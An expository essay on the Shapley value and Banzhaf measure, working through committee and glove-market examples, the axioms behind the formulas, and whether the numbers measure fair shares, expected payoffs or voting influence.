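# Do Shapley and Banzhaf values measure real influence, or only fair shares?

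## The Shapley value, the Banzhaf measure and three ways to read them

The Shapley value and the Banzhaf measure are formulas from game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each person's result depends on what others do. Both calculate a number for each member of a group from what every possible subgroup could achieve by itself. Economists use the Shapley value to study how people might share the proceeds of working or trading together. Political scientists use both formulas to compare the power of voters in parliaments, councils and shareholders' meetings. The formulas are named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley and the lawyer John Banzhaf. When applied to voting, the Shapley value is called the Shapley-Shubik index, also after Shapley's co-author Martin Shubik.

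### Games described by what groups can do

A coalitional game consists of a set of players and a rule, v. The players may be people, parties, firms or anything else that can join a group or stay out of it. The rule assigns a worth v(S) to every possible group S of players. The empty group has a worth of zero, and the group containing all the players is called the grand coalition. The description includes nothing else about the players, such as what they want, whom they trust or how well they argue.

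The meaning of "worth" depends on the application. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, takes v(S) to be the amount that the group S can be sure of winning whatever everyone else does. He requires that people lose almost nothing by carrying out threats against a group, since otherwise v(S) understates what the group can get. He also requires that the players have money, or something like it, that they can freely give one another. In a vote, v(S) is 1 if the members of S can pass a motion by all voting yes, and 0 if they cannot. Napel (2017), in *Voting Power*, adds the usual requirement that a winning group still wins when more people join it.

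The marginal contribution of a player i to a group S is the value i adds by joining, v(S with i) minus v(S). A null player adds nothing to any group. Most players add more to some groups than to others, and the Shapley value and the Banzhaf measure are two ways of averaging a player's marginal contributions across groups.

### A committee of three

Suppose A has 50 votes, B has 49 and C has 1, and a motion needs 51 to pass. The Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *Power in Weighted Voting Systems*, an interactive calculator, uses the same numbers and calls the example famous. A can pass a motion with B, with C, or with both. B and C together have only 50 votes, so they fail, and no one can pass a motion alone. Therefore v is 1 for the groups AB, AC and ABC, and 0 for every other group. B's 49 votes are worth exactly as much as C's single vote, because either gives A enough votes to pass a motion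 and neither B nor C can pass one without A.

The Shapley value is a player's marginal contribution averaged over all orders in which the players could join. Three players can join in six orders.

| Order of joining | Running total of votes | Who turns a losing group into a winning one |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 50, 99, 100 | B |
| A, C, B | 50, 51, 100 | C |
| B, A, C | 49, 99, 100 | A |
| B, C, A | 49, 50, 100 | A |
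| C, A, B | 1, 51, 100 | A |
| C, B, A | 1, 50, 100 | A |

In each order, the voter in the last column is pivotal and has a marginal contribution of 1, while the other two have 0. A is pivotal in four of the six orders, and B and C in one each. The Shapley-Shubik index is therefore (2/3, 1/6, 1/6).

Ten players can join in more than three and a half million orders, so in practice it is easier to go group by group. With n players, the Shapley value of player i is

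φᵢ = Σ [ s! (n − s − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S that does not contain i, and s is the number of members in S. The fraction is the share of all orders in which the members of S come first and i comes next. There are s! ways to arrange the players before i, (n − s − 1)! ways to arrange those after, and n! orders in total. A gets 1/6 for joining B, 1/6 for joining C and 1/3 for joining both, which makes 2/3 again. B adds something only when it joins A alone, which has a weight of 1/6.

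Shapley values always sum to the worth of the grand coalition. As players join one at a time, the coalition's worth goes from zero to that total, so their contributions sum to it in every order, and averaging over orders preserves the sum. The values therefore look like shares of something, even when nobody is dividing anything.

The Banzhaf measure uses combinations of votes rather than orders. A person is decisive if they could change the result while everyone else's votes stay fixed. Banzhaf (1968), in *One Man, 3.312 Votes*, measures voting power by the fraction of all voting combinations in which a voter is decisive. For each member of the committee, the other two can vote in four ways. The table gives the yes votes without and then with that member.

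| Voter | Both others vote yes | Only the larger of the two votes yes | Only the smaller votes yes | Neither votes yes | Decisive in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 → 100, decisive | 49 → 99, decisive | 1 → 51, decisive | 0 → 50, no | 3/4 |
| B | 51 → 100, no | 50 → 99, decisive | 1 → 50, no | 0 → 49, no | 1/4 |
| C | 99 → 100, no | 50 → 51, decisive | 49 → 50, no | 0 → 1, no | 1/4 |

In symbols, following Napel, the Banzhaf measure of voter i is

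ψᵢ = [ 1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹ ] × Σ [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum again runs over every group S without i. The bracket on the right is the same one as before. Only the weights have changed. The Banzhaf measure gives each of the four groups that A might join a weight of 1/4. The Shapley value gives 1/3 to the empty group, 1/6 to B alone, 1/6 to C alone and 1/3 to B and C together, so that every size of group counts equally, however many groups there are of that size. That is the entire difference between 2/3 and 3/4.

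The Banzhaf numbers here add up to 5/4. They need not add up to 1, because the number of decisive voters depends on how everyone votes. If A votes yes while B and C vote no, B and C are both decisive, but if all three vote no, nobody is. Many users still divide each number by the total, which gives the normalised Banzhaf measure, here (3/5, 1/5, 1/5).

The rescaling can mislead, and *Voting Power Measurement* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2004) gives a small example. Two committees each need three votes to pass a motion. In the first, three members have one vote each and the fourth has none, so the fourth is a null player. In the second, all four members have one vote. The first member's Banzhaf measure is 1/4 in the first committee and 3/8 in the second, because there are more ways for exactly two others to vote in favour. The normalised figure falls from 1/3 to 1/4, because the first member's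 measure is a smaller share of a larger total. Anyone who read the normalised figure as an amount of influence would wrongly conclude that the first member had lost influence.

### The same game with gloves

The next example is a market instead of a committee. A owns a right-hand glove, and B and C each own a left-hand glove. A pair sells for a dollar, and a single glove is worthless. A can make a dollar with either B or C. All three together still make only a dollar, since they have one right-hand glove between them. B and C can make nothing without A.

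These worths are the same as the committee's, so the Shapley values are too. Shapley's table for glove markets of many sizes lists .667 for the owner of the scarce glove and .167 for each of the others when there are one right-hand glove and two left-hand ones. *An experimental Nash program* (Chessa, Hanaki and colleagues, 2023) uses the same market and reports the same values.

The committee and the market are therefore the same game mathematically, but the players face different problems. The traders have a dollar to split, so we can ask how they will split it or how they should. The committee members are deciding whether to pass a motion and may have nothing to split.

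### What A has two thirds of

Someone who reports that A has a Shapley value of 2/3 could be making a claim about fairness, that A ought to get two thirds of the dollar. Shapley calls the value a "fair division" solution, in quotation marks, and Chessa and colleagues write without the quotation marks that it distributes the total fairly. The claim is true if people ought to share what they make together according to what each adds on average, or if a fair division must satisfy the axioms, the conditions from which Shapley derived the formula. It is false if some other principle is better, such as equal division, which would give A a third. One might also argue that A does not deserve a premium for happening to hold the scarce glove. Watching real traders cannot settle this by itself, because people often accept unfair terms.

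The Shapley value is only one of the rules that pay people for what they contribute. Shapley gives the example of a landlord who owns a field and peasants who supply the labour. Suppose, for illustration, that one peasant can raise a crop worth 60 and two can raise a crop worth 90. The landlord adds 0, 60 or 90 by arriving first, second or third. The average of these is the landlord's Shapley value, 50, which leaves 20 for each peasant. Under pure competition, each peasant would instead earn the 30 that the last worker adds, and the landlord would keep 30 rather than 50. Both rules use marginal contributions, but the Shapley value averages them over all orders of arrival, while competition sets every peasant's wage by what the last worker adds.

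The same 2/3 could be a forecast that A will get two thirds of the dollar on average. Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, describes the value as an a priori evaluation of a player's prospects, and Felsenthal and Machover report that game theorists widely take it as a prediction of a player's expected share in a fixed prize. For voting, they use the name P-power for the share a voter can expect of a fixed prize won by the winning side. The forecast is only about the average, and A may never receive exactly two thirds. If each trader received his or her marginal contribution on joining, A would get the whole dollar in four of the six orders and nothing in the other two.

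The definition does not require traders to bargain like that. Shapley introduces the random order as a convenient form for calculation, and Felsenthal and Machover call it a common mistake to think that the value needs such a story to justify it. But a forecast is right only if the way people actually bargain gives A an average of two thirds over many repetitions. It is wrong if A plays B and C off against each other until a left-hand glove costs nothing, which Shapley says would be the outcome under a competitive price system. It is also wrong if the three split the dollar equally, or if they quarrel and sell no gloves.

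In many votes there is nothing for the forecast to predict. Felsenthal and Machover point out that the result of a vote is often a public good or a public bad, which affects winners and losers alike. If the committee votes for cleaner air, C breathes it whichever way C voted.

Finally, 2/3 could be a measure of influence, meaning that A settles the outcome in two thirds of cases. Felsenthal and Machover call influence over whether a motion passes I-power, and it makes sense even when there is no prize to share. But it is unclear what counts as a case. A is pivotal in four of the six orders, yet every order ends with all three members voting yes, and in a unanimous vote A is decisive while B and C are not, whatever the order. If the cases are combinations of votes, A settles three quarters of them. So A's influence could be either 2/3 or 3/4, depending on how cases are defined.

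Which of them is right, if either, depends on how people vote. Three quarters is the correct frequency if B and C each support half of all motions, independently of each other. Kurz and Napel (2018) show in *The roll call interpretation of the Shapley value* that the Shapley value equals the probability of being pivotal in a roll call if and only if votes are "exchangeable", which roughly means that swapping the voters' names would not change any of the probabilities.

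We can easily invent committees in which both numbers are badly off. If B and C always oppose each other, A settles every case, because exactly one of them supports any given motion, but A settles none if B and C vote against everything. If A and B always vote together, C never affects the outcome. The worths v(S) are identical in all these committees, so each measure gives the same values in all of them.

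For this reason voting theorists separate a priori power, which is computed from the decision rule alone, from actual power, which also takes into account voters' real preferences, alliances and habits. Banzhaf says explicitly that he measures a priori power. In his sense, a Republican in a solidly Democratic state has the same voting power as any other voter there.

Influence is also different from success, which is being on the winning side. Of the eight ways the three committee members can vote, A is on the winning side in seven, and B and C in five each. A fourth member with a seat but no votes would agree with the result in half of all combinations without ever affecting it.

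The Shapley-Shubik index is also limited as a measure of influence because its values always sum to one. If three members have one vote each, each member's index is 1/3 whether a motion needs two votes or all three. Yet each member is decisive in half of the combinations of the other two members' votes under majority rule, and in only a quarter under unanimity. Felsenthal and Machover count this among the reasons why a measure of shares cannot be the only measure of voting power.

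Shapley and Shubik (1954), in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*, present their index as an evaluation of "the division of power", a phrase that could refer to shares or to influence. Laruelle and Valenciano, in *Voting power*, ask whether this power is the value of a sort of bargaining situation or the likelihood of being decisive. They advise looking first at what the committee can do. If it can only accept or reject outside proposals, it is at least sensible to ask about the likelihood of being decisive. If it can adjust a proposal until everyone agrees, it makes more sense to ask about bargaining. Many real committees do both at different times.

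Four orders out of six give A two thirds, whether that number is read as what A deserves, what A will receive or how often A settles the matter, so checking the arithmetic cannot show which reading is true. To tell whether the numbers describe the influence of voters, bargainers, members of a network or software agents, or what they receive, we need to know how they would have to behave for that to be true, and whether they do behave that way. If they don't, the numbers may still prescribe fair shares, but we would still need to ask whether people have good reason to think those shares fair.

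## What the axioms prove and what they leave open

In 1953 Shapley wrote down a few conditions that he thought any evaluation of a game should meet, and proved that only one formula meets them all. He chose the formula for that reason, not because it averages over orders of joining. People who call the Shapley value fair usually rely on this proof, and Shapley and Shubik relied on it when they proposed their index of voting power. But such a proof supports an interpretation of the formula only if the conditions make sense under that interpretation.

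### The four axioms

Moretti and Patrone (2008) give the conditions in their modern form in *Transversality of the Shapley value*. Each condition restricts the rule that assigns a number to each player in a game.

- Efficiency: the players' numbers sum to the worth of the grand coalition.
- Symmetry: two players get the same number if they would add the same amount to every group that contains neither of them.
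- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any group gets zero.
- Additivity: if we combine two games by adding up each group's worths, each player's number in the combined game is the sum of that player's numbers in the two games.

Exactly one rule satisfies all four for every game, and it is the Shapley value.

The proof begins with games in which a group is worth 1 if it contains every member of some set S, and 0 otherwise. Everyone outside S is a null player and gets zero. The members of S are interchangeable, so they get equal numbers, and by efficiency those numbers sum to 1. If S has s members, each gets 1/s. Every other game can be written in exactly one way as a sum of these games, each multiplied by a positive or negative number, so additivity fixes every player's number.

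In the committee with 50, 49 and 1 votes, A needs B or C to pass a motion. We can build this game by adding two others, one in which A and B must agree and one in which A and C must agree. The sum counts the full committee twice, so we subtract the game in which all three must agree.

| Game | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B must agree | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| A and C must agree | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
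| Subtract: all three must agree | −1/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| Total | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

These are the same values that we get from the six orders of joining, though nobody has joined anything.

### The axioms as rules for sharing money

Suppose first that the players have money to share. Efficiency then means that they share all of it, which is hard to object to if they should be working together at all. Moretti and Patrone give the example of two people who can each earn 1 alone but nothing together. Under an "efficient" rule, they would team up and divide zero.

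Symmetry gives equal shares to people who contribute equally. If B and C own identical gloves, they get identical shares, even if B is destitute or C spent a month sewing. The null player axiom gives nothing to anyone who contributes nothing, which is natural among business partners but harsh in a family with a baby. Both axioms reflect the view that only contribution matters. People can reasonably disagree with that view, and some subjects in experiments do.

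Additivity has attracted the most criticism. In their 1957 textbook, *Games and Decisions*, Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa objected that people may play two games differently when they play them together. Suppose A, B and C trade gloves and shoes. A owns the only right-hand glove, and B and C each own a left-hand glove. B owns the only right shoe, and A and C each own a left shoe. A pair of either kind sells for a dollar. The Shapley values are (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) for gloves and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6) for shoes, so by additivity C should get 1/3 of a dollar overall. But A and B can make both pairs without C. If they bargain over gloves and shoes together, they can agree to buy from each other, and C may get nothing.

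One reply is that the value was never meant to settle such a bargain. Shapley describes it as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random, and expectations always add. Moretti and Patrone point out that Luce and Raiffa were criticising a different use of the value, as an arbitration scheme. The reply works for a player who cares only about average payoffs. Roth (1977), in *The Shapley Value as a von Neumann-Morgenstern Utility*, proves that the value equals what playing the game is worth to a player if and only if the player is neutral towards both the ordinary risk of a lottery and the "strategic" risk of dealing with other players. A cautious trader in C's position might sell the chance to play for much less than a third of a dollar.

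Additivity also looks more natural when people share costs. Two towns that build a road and a sewer together would probably want each town's total to be the same whether the builder sends one bill or two.

The best reply is that we can do without the axiom. Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, keeps efficiency and symmetry but replaces the other two axioms with a single condition: if a player's marginal contribution to every group is at least as large in one game as in another, so is the player's share. Again, only the Shapley value satisfies these requirements. The proof needs only marginality, the weaker condition that a player's share depends solely on that player's own marginal contributions.

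The null player axiom follows easily. In a game where every group is worth zero, efficiency and symmetry give everyone zero. A null player in any other game has the same marginal contributions as in that game, all zero, and so must also get zero. With more work, Young derives additivity as well.

Marginality excludes some rules that sound fair. Moretti and Patrone mention one that gives each person a share of the total proportional to what the group would lose if that person left. When the landlord and the two peasants raise a crop worth 90, the group would lose 90 if the landlord left and 30 if one peasant left, so the landlord gets 54 and each peasant 18. If one peasant also has a garden that yields 30 whether or not anyone else is there, the total is 120, and the proportional rule raises the landlord's share to 60, although the landlord contributes nothing to the garden. Under the Shapley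 value, the landlord's share stays at 50 and the gardener keeps the extra 30.

That is a good argument for marginality, but it doesn't fully answer Luce and Raiffa. In the market for gloves and shoes, C would add a dollar to A alone or to B alone. Anyone who thinks C should still get nothing must think C's share depends on something else, such as what A and B can do without C. This is the idea behind the core, the set of divisions of the total that no subgroup could improve on by acting alone. Since A and B can make two dollars on their own, every division in the core leaves C with nothing. Shapley's axioms, by contrast, don't require a division that the players would accept. In *Cooperative Games*, Serrano (2007) uses the core as his example of a prediction about what people will get and the Shapley value as his example of a recommendation about what they should get, though he warns that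 authors disagree about this.

In *Fair Division by Contribution*, Bei, Lu and colleagues (2026) openly recommend the Shapley value as a "normative fairness benchmark" for dividing resources among people who would make better or worse use of them. In their example, an agency has $200,000 for five research proposals, each of which can use up to $100,000. The proposals produce 10, 3.1, 3, 2 and 1 units of social value per dollar. The agency would produce the most value by funding the first two fully, but then the third would get nothing despite being almost as good as the second. To find the Shapley values, Bei and colleagues define the worth of a group of proposals as the most value the group could produce with the whole budget.

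No division of the budget gives every proposal its Shapley value, because the best proposal cannot pass on part of the value it creates. The agency comes closest by giving the five proposals about $62,000, $39,000, $38,000, $32,500 and $29,000, so that each produces at least 72% of its Shapley value. With this division, the proposals produce 947 thousand units instead of the possible 1,310 thousand. Whether the added fairness justifies the lost output is a moral question, and Bei and colleagues treat it as one.

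### The same axioms applied to votes

Now suppose the players are voting on a motion and we want to know how much influence each has. The null player axiom is still reasonable, because a vote that could never change the result gives you no influence. You might persuade other people, but v contains no information about that.

Symmetry is reasonable for a priori power, since two members with interchangeable places in the decision rule have the same opportunities under it. It fails for actual power. The rule for the committee of A, B and C treats B and C alike. Suppose B votes for everything, while A and C each independently support half of all motions. Then C is never decisive, because with B always in favor, A's vote alone settles the outcome. B is decisive whenever A votes yes and C votes no, which is a quarter of the time.

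Additivity has no force when we consider only voting games. In a voting game, also called a "simple game", every group is worth 0 or 1. If we add two such games, the grand coalition is worth 2, so the sum is not a voting game. As Moretti and Patrone note, additivity therefore rules out nothing, and the other three axioms are too weak to single out one index.

In 1954 Shapley and Shubik claimed, in italics, that any scheme for assigning power to the members of a committee either gives their index or "leads to logical inconsistency". Felsenthal and Machover point out that this is false. Shapley and Shubik cited Shapley's 1953 proof, but it concerns rules that apply to all coalitional games. For voting games alone, the normalised Banzhaf measure also satisfies efficiency, symmetry and the null player axiom, and it gives A, B and C 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. An index that John Deegan and Edward Packel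 proposed in 1978 satisfies the same axioms. They assumed that the only groups that form are winning ones that need every member, that all such groups are equally likely, and that the members of the winning group share equally. Here those groups are AB and AC, so the index is (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). Felsenthal and Machover think that this index behaves grotesquely in some cases, but it isn't logically inconsistent.

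Critics of Shapley and Shubik deny that a vote is a special case of sharing a total. Someone could defend Shapley and Shubik by insisting that an index of voting power must come from a rule for all coalitional games, but this would assume what the critics deny.

Pradeep Dubey repaired the proof in 1975. He replaced addition with two operations that always combine a pair of voting rules into another voting rule. Under the first combined rule, a motion passes if it passes under at least one of the original rules. Under the second, it must pass under both. Dubey's transfer axiom is that a member's powers under the two combined rules have the same sum as the member's powers under the two original rules. The Shapley-Shubik index is the only index that satisfies transfer, efficiency, symmetry and the null player axiom.

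Suppose that one rule requires A and B to agree, and the other requires A and C to agree. A proposal passes under at least one of these rules exactly when it passes in the committee with 50, 49 and 1 votes, and it passes under both only if all three members agree. A's index is 1/2 under each original rule and 1/3 under unanimity, so it must be 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3 in the committee.

Felsenthal and Machover say that Dubey's axiom is "by no means compelling" for a measure of voting power. They may be right, but the Banzhaf measure satisfies it too. It gives A 1/2 under each of the original rules, 3/4 in the committee and 1/4 under unanimity, so both pairs sum to 1. The same holds for any two rules, because a group's worths under "at least one" and "both" always have the same sum as its worths under the original two, and the Banzhaf measure is a weighted sum of differences between worths. It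 also satisfies symmetry and the null player axiom. Efficiency is the only one of Dubey's four axioms that it violates. The axiomatic case for preferring the Shapley-Shubik index as a measure of influence therefore depends on whether influence adds up to a fixed total.

### Does influence have a fixed total?

When people divide a dollar, giving A another ten cents leaves ten cents less for the others. Influence over a vote doesn't have to be divided this way, because two people can both be decisive at once without either reducing the other's influence.

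The table compares four decision rules for a committee of three.

| A motion passes if | Banzhaf measures of A, B, C | Their sum | Shapley-Shubik index |
|---|---|---|---|
| all three agree | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| A agrees | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and at least one other agree | 3/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 5/4 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
| any two agree | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 3/2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

The sum in the third column is the average number of decisive members when all combinations of votes are equally likely. It doubles when the committee changes from unanimity to majority rule, while the Shapley-Shubik index stays the same. An unchanged index is right for measuring shares, because three interchangeable people should expect equal shares of a prize under either rule, but it is not right for measuring influence.

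The gap grows with the size of the committee. Machover, in *Notions of A Priori Voting Power*, compares two committees of seven. Under unanimity, a member is decisive in only one of the 64 ways the other six can vote. Under majority rule, a member is decisive in 20 of them. Each member's Shapley-Shubik index is 1/7 under both rules.

More influence is not always better for the person who has it. Machover adds that a voter who expects to disagree with everyone else would prefer a unanimity rule, and calls this the "Thatcher-in-Europe syndrome". Such a voter gives up most chances to get a motion passed in return for being able to block any motion they oppose.

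In *I-Power and P-Power*, Turnovec, Mercik and Mazurkiewicz question whether the sum of the Banzhaf measures means anything. They argue that a committee has power because someone has authorised it to decide, and that neither the quota nor the distribution of votes among members changes this power. If so, we need to know only each member's share of it.

We can set the committee's total power at 100% and ask how it is divided. But then we can't use the shares to tell whether a member gains or loses influence when the voting rule changes, which people who design voting systems often want to know. The Banzhaf measure also doesn't require the sum of the members' figures to mean anything, since we can calculate how often A is decisive without adding anyone else's figure.

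### What each author was trying to measure

Much of this confusion comes from the order in which people made their discoveries. Felsenthal and Machover begin their history with Luther Martin, a Maryland delegate to the American constitutional convention of 1787. Martin feared that the representatives of each large state would vote together and dominate the House of Representatives, and he tried to show that a bloc's power need not be proportional to its number of votes. He was right in general, but Felsenthal and Machover find that in the case that worried him, the thirteen states' Banzhaf measures would have been almost exactly proportional to their votes.

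Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist and psychiatrist, gave the first scientific account of voting power in 1946. He measured a voter's power by how far the voter's chance of being on the winning side exceeds one half, assuming that everyone else votes at random. He also saw that this excess is half the probability of being decisive. In the committee of 50, 49 and 1, A is on the winning side in seven of the eight combinations of votes. That exceeds one half by 3/8, which is half of A's Banzhaf measure of 3/4. In 1952 Penrose doubled his measure, which made it identical to what is now called the Banzhaf measure.

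Penrose was asking about influence, and his account involved no prize to divide. He used it to argue that a world assembly should give nations voting power in line with the square roots of their electorates, so that a nation with four times as many voters as another would have twice as much power. Felsenthal and Machover find almost no mention of him in the main literature on voting power until the late 1990s.

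Shapley and Shubik seemed to be founding the study of voting power in 1954. They came to it from games in which players divide a total, and they treated a vote as one of these. Shapley later explained what the players in a vote divide: "the acquisition of power is the payoff." This makes some sense for parties dividing up cabinet posts, but little for a vote on clean air.

In the early 1960s the US Supreme Court ruled that votes in different districts should have as nearly equal worth as possible. This prompted Banzhaf to try to show that giving legislators different numbers of votes would not achieve this. In his first article, in 1965, he defined power as the ability to affect outcomes. He rejected the Shapley-Shubik index because it came from a theory in which players try to maximise their winnings, which he thought an unreasonable way to describe a legislature. He also said he assumed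 nothing about how likely the different combinations of votes were. Felsenthal and Machover reply that without such an assumption he had no reason to count the combinations equally, and in his later articles he called them equally likely. In those articles he also played down his disagreement with Shapley and Shubik, writing that the two measures were substantially in accord.

In a 1971 book chapter, the sociologist James Coleman objected that the usual problem in a collective body is controlling what the body does, not dividing the spoils among the winners. An action has consequences for each member, and the winners cannot redistribute those consequences among themselves.

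Coleman proposed three measures to replace the single index. The power of the whole body to act is the proportion of all combinations of votes in which a motion passes. A member's power to prevent action is the probability that the member is decisive given that the motion passes, and a member's power to initiate action is the probability that the member is decisive given that it fails. In a committee of three under majority rule, all three measures are 1/2. Under unanimity, the committee's power to act is only 1/8, each member's power to prevent action is 1, and each member's power to initiate action is 1/7. Each member's Banzhaf measure under unanimity is 1/4, which combines a complete veto with very little power to initiate action. In the 1968 version of *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, Coleman describes the power given by the rules as a useful input to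 predictions of behaviour, but not a basis for them.

In 1998, Felsenthal, Machover and William Zwicker named the two ideas I-power, for influence, and P-power, for the expected share of a prize. In Machover's account, people who care about I-power vote for the policies they prefer, whether or not the ballot is secret, while people who care about P-power want to be on the winning side to get a share of the prize. They must bargain and make binding agreements before the vote, which a secret ballot makes impossible because nobody can check who kept the bargain.

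Felsenthal and Machover charge that for decades most writers, including themselves in 1995, confused influence with shares and treated it as though it were money. Their best example is the philosopher Brian Barry, who dismissed the Banzhaf index in 1980 as "a mere gimmick" because he believed it was a poor measure of shares. The measure he proposed instead was Penrose's original one, which is half of Banzhaf's. R. J. Johnston had used the normalised Banzhaf measure to study European institutions. Michael Laver objected that when several parties could each bring down a winning coalition, they ought to share the credit, and Johnston changed the index so that they did. But a party that can bring down a coalition alone has that ability in full, even if two other parties have it too. Dividing the credit would be sensible if the parties were sharing a prize.

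Turnovec and colleagues reject the distinction, at least as a way of sorting the formulas. The Banzhaf measure is also an average of marginal contributions, so we could use it to divide a cake. The Shapley-Shubik index is also a probability of being pivotal, which we can define without mentioning a prize. They suggest ranking the members by how strongly they support a proposal and assuming that all rankings are equally likely. Philip Straffin had already derived the index from a voting model without bargaining in 1977.

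The origin of a formula doesn't determine what it can measure. Felsenthal and Machover concede that Straffin's derivation gives a measure of influence, but they object that his voters behave like clones of one another, so the measure is no longer a priori. A share still differs from influence, whichever formula we use for either. And once we defend the index as a probability, the axioms no longer support it, and the defence depends on whether people vote as the probability assumes.

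Machover doubts that the axioms establish much even about shares. He knows of no convincing account of bargaining among more than two voters that leads to the Shapley-Shubik index. He concludes that the justification for using the index to measure P-power depends entirely on how convincing we find Shapley's axioms, and he calls this justification "rather vulnerable".

### Who counts as one player

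The axioms don't tell us how to draw up the list of players they apply to. Suppose that Alice and Bob can earn 300 together and nothing apart. Each has a Shapley value of 150. Bob then puts his tools in a safe that only Carol can open, so the work can't go ahead without her consent. Carol does nothing else. All three are now necessary, so by symmetry and efficiency each gets 100. If Carol gives Bob 75 of her 100, he has 175 and she has 25. Alice has lost 50, although she does the same work as before and the total is still 300. With eight people like Carol instead of one, Alice would get 30.

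This does not contradict the theorem. Carol is not a null player, because the others cannot earn anything without her. We might protect Alice by ignoring the safe and counting Bob and Carol as one person. That seems fair if they set up the arrangement to get more money, and less fair if Carol had owned the safe all along. The worths v(S) are the same in both cases, so we need some other principle to distinguish them.

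Bob gained by splitting because it added a second necessary person on his side, but in other games players gain by merging. In the glove market, B and C have Shapley values of 1/6 each. If they merge and sell only as a pair, neither they nor A can earn anything without the other side, so each side gets half a dollar. The merger raises B and C's joint share from 1/3 to 1/2 because A can no longer choose between them.

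In weighted voting, too, the effect of a merger depends on what we measure. Felsenthal and Machover consider a committee whose members have 6, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1 votes, with 11 needed to pass a motion. When the largest member takes over the vote of one of the smallest, it has 7 votes, but its normalised Banzhaf index falls from 11/23 (about 47.8%) to 17/36 (about 47.2%). In this bloc paradox, a voter seems to lose power by gaining votes. In 1995 Felsenthal and Machover thought the paradox serious enough to disqualify the index.

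They changed their minds when they looked at the measure before rescaling. The largest member is decisive in 33/64 of all combinations before the takeover and 34/64 after it, so the extra vote does help. But each of the four remaining small members rises from 1/64 to 2/64. The sum of all members' measures grows by a larger percentage than the largest member's own measure, so that member's share of the sum shrinks.

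Turnovec and colleagues give an example in which a member seems to gain by throwing a vote away. The members have 6, 4, 1, 1 and 1 votes, and a motion needs 9. If the largest member gives up one of its six votes, its normalised Banzhaf measure rises from 9/19 to 1/2, but its original Banzhaf measure, the probability of being decisive, falls from 9/16 to 8/16. The Shapley-Shubik index never rises in this way, which they count in its favour. The example is a reason not to use the normalised Banzhaf measure alone, as they also say, but because the original measure falls, the example is no objection to it.

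The original measure still depends on who counts as one player. If Alice and Bob must both approve a motion, each has a Banzhaf measure of 1/2. If Carol must approve as well, each of the three has 1/4. Bob and Carol's measures sum to what Bob had alone, but Alice's has halved, because Bob and Carol, voting independently, both say yes only a quarter of the time, whereas Bob alone says yes half the time. If Carol always does as Bob tells her, nothing has changed for Alice and her measure should still be 1/2. We therefore have to know something about how people vote before we can decide how many players there are.

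## The voting behaviour that would turn an index into a probability

In the committee with 50, 49 and 1 votes, A has a Banzhaf measure of 3/4 and a Shapley-Shubik index of 2/3. Each number equals the probability that A is decisive under a particular assumption about how the members vote. A is decisive whenever B or C votes yes. B is decisive when A votes yes and C votes no, and C is decisive when A votes yes and B votes no. A member's probability of being decisive therefore depends on how the other two vote.

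### Independent votes

If each member votes yes with probability 1/2, independently of the others, a member's Banzhaf measure is the probability that their vote is decisive. All combinations of the other members' votes are then equally likely, so this probability equals the share of combinations in which the member is decisive, which is what the measure calculates.

Members can still have preferences about individual motions. Napel describes a version, due to Philip Straffin, in which each member has a separate probability of voting yes, and each of these probabilities is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. B is then decisive with probability p_A(1 − p_C). Both factors average 1/2, and because they vary independently, their product averages 1/4. A may be nearly certain to support one motion and oppose the next. But A must support half of all motions in the long run, and A's attitude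 to a motion must be independent of B's and C's.

### One shared probability

Straffin's other assumption, homogeneity, is that all the members have the same probability p of voting yes on a given motion, and that p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. We can think of p as the motion's general appeal. Once p is fixed, the members vote independently, so A is decisive with probability 1 − (1 − p)², and B and C are each decisive with probability p(1 − p).

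| Appeal of the motion, p | A decisive | B decisive | C decisive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Average over all p | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

The last row comes from two integrals:

A: 1 − ∫₀¹ (1 − p)² dp = 1 − 1/3 = 2/3

B and C: ∫₀¹ p(1 − p) dp = 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6

These are the Shapley-Shubik indices. The same calculation works for any voting rule. Suppose there are n voters, and each independently votes yes with probability p, the motion's appeal. The probability that exactly the s members of a group S vote yes, among everyone except voter i, is then pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ⁻¹. Setting p to 1/2 gives 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, the weight in the Banzhaf formula. Averaging uniformly over p from 0 to 1 gives s!(n − s − 1)!/n!, the weight in the Shapley formula.

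An index gives A's probability of being decisive under every voting rule only if, for each group of the other members, its formula uses the actual probability that exactly that group votes yes. This is because, for any such group, we can devise a rule that makes A decisive only when exactly that group votes yes. In a single committee, a different pattern of voting might happen to give the same numbers.

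This requirement is stricter than the one for a roll call, where any exchangeable votes give the Shapley-Shubik index. Independent votes with probability 1/2 are exchangeable, so if members cast them one at a time in a random order, A settles the result 2/3 of the time, but A is decisive 3/4 of the time. The two figures can differ because several members can be decisive in the same vote, while only one can settle each roll call.

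Independence and homogeneity imply very different voting patterns. In a committee of 100 people, homogeneity makes every number of yes votes from 0 to 100 equally likely, so unanimous support is as common as an even split. If each member instead votes yes independently with probability 1/2, more than 95% of motions get between 40 and 60 yes votes.

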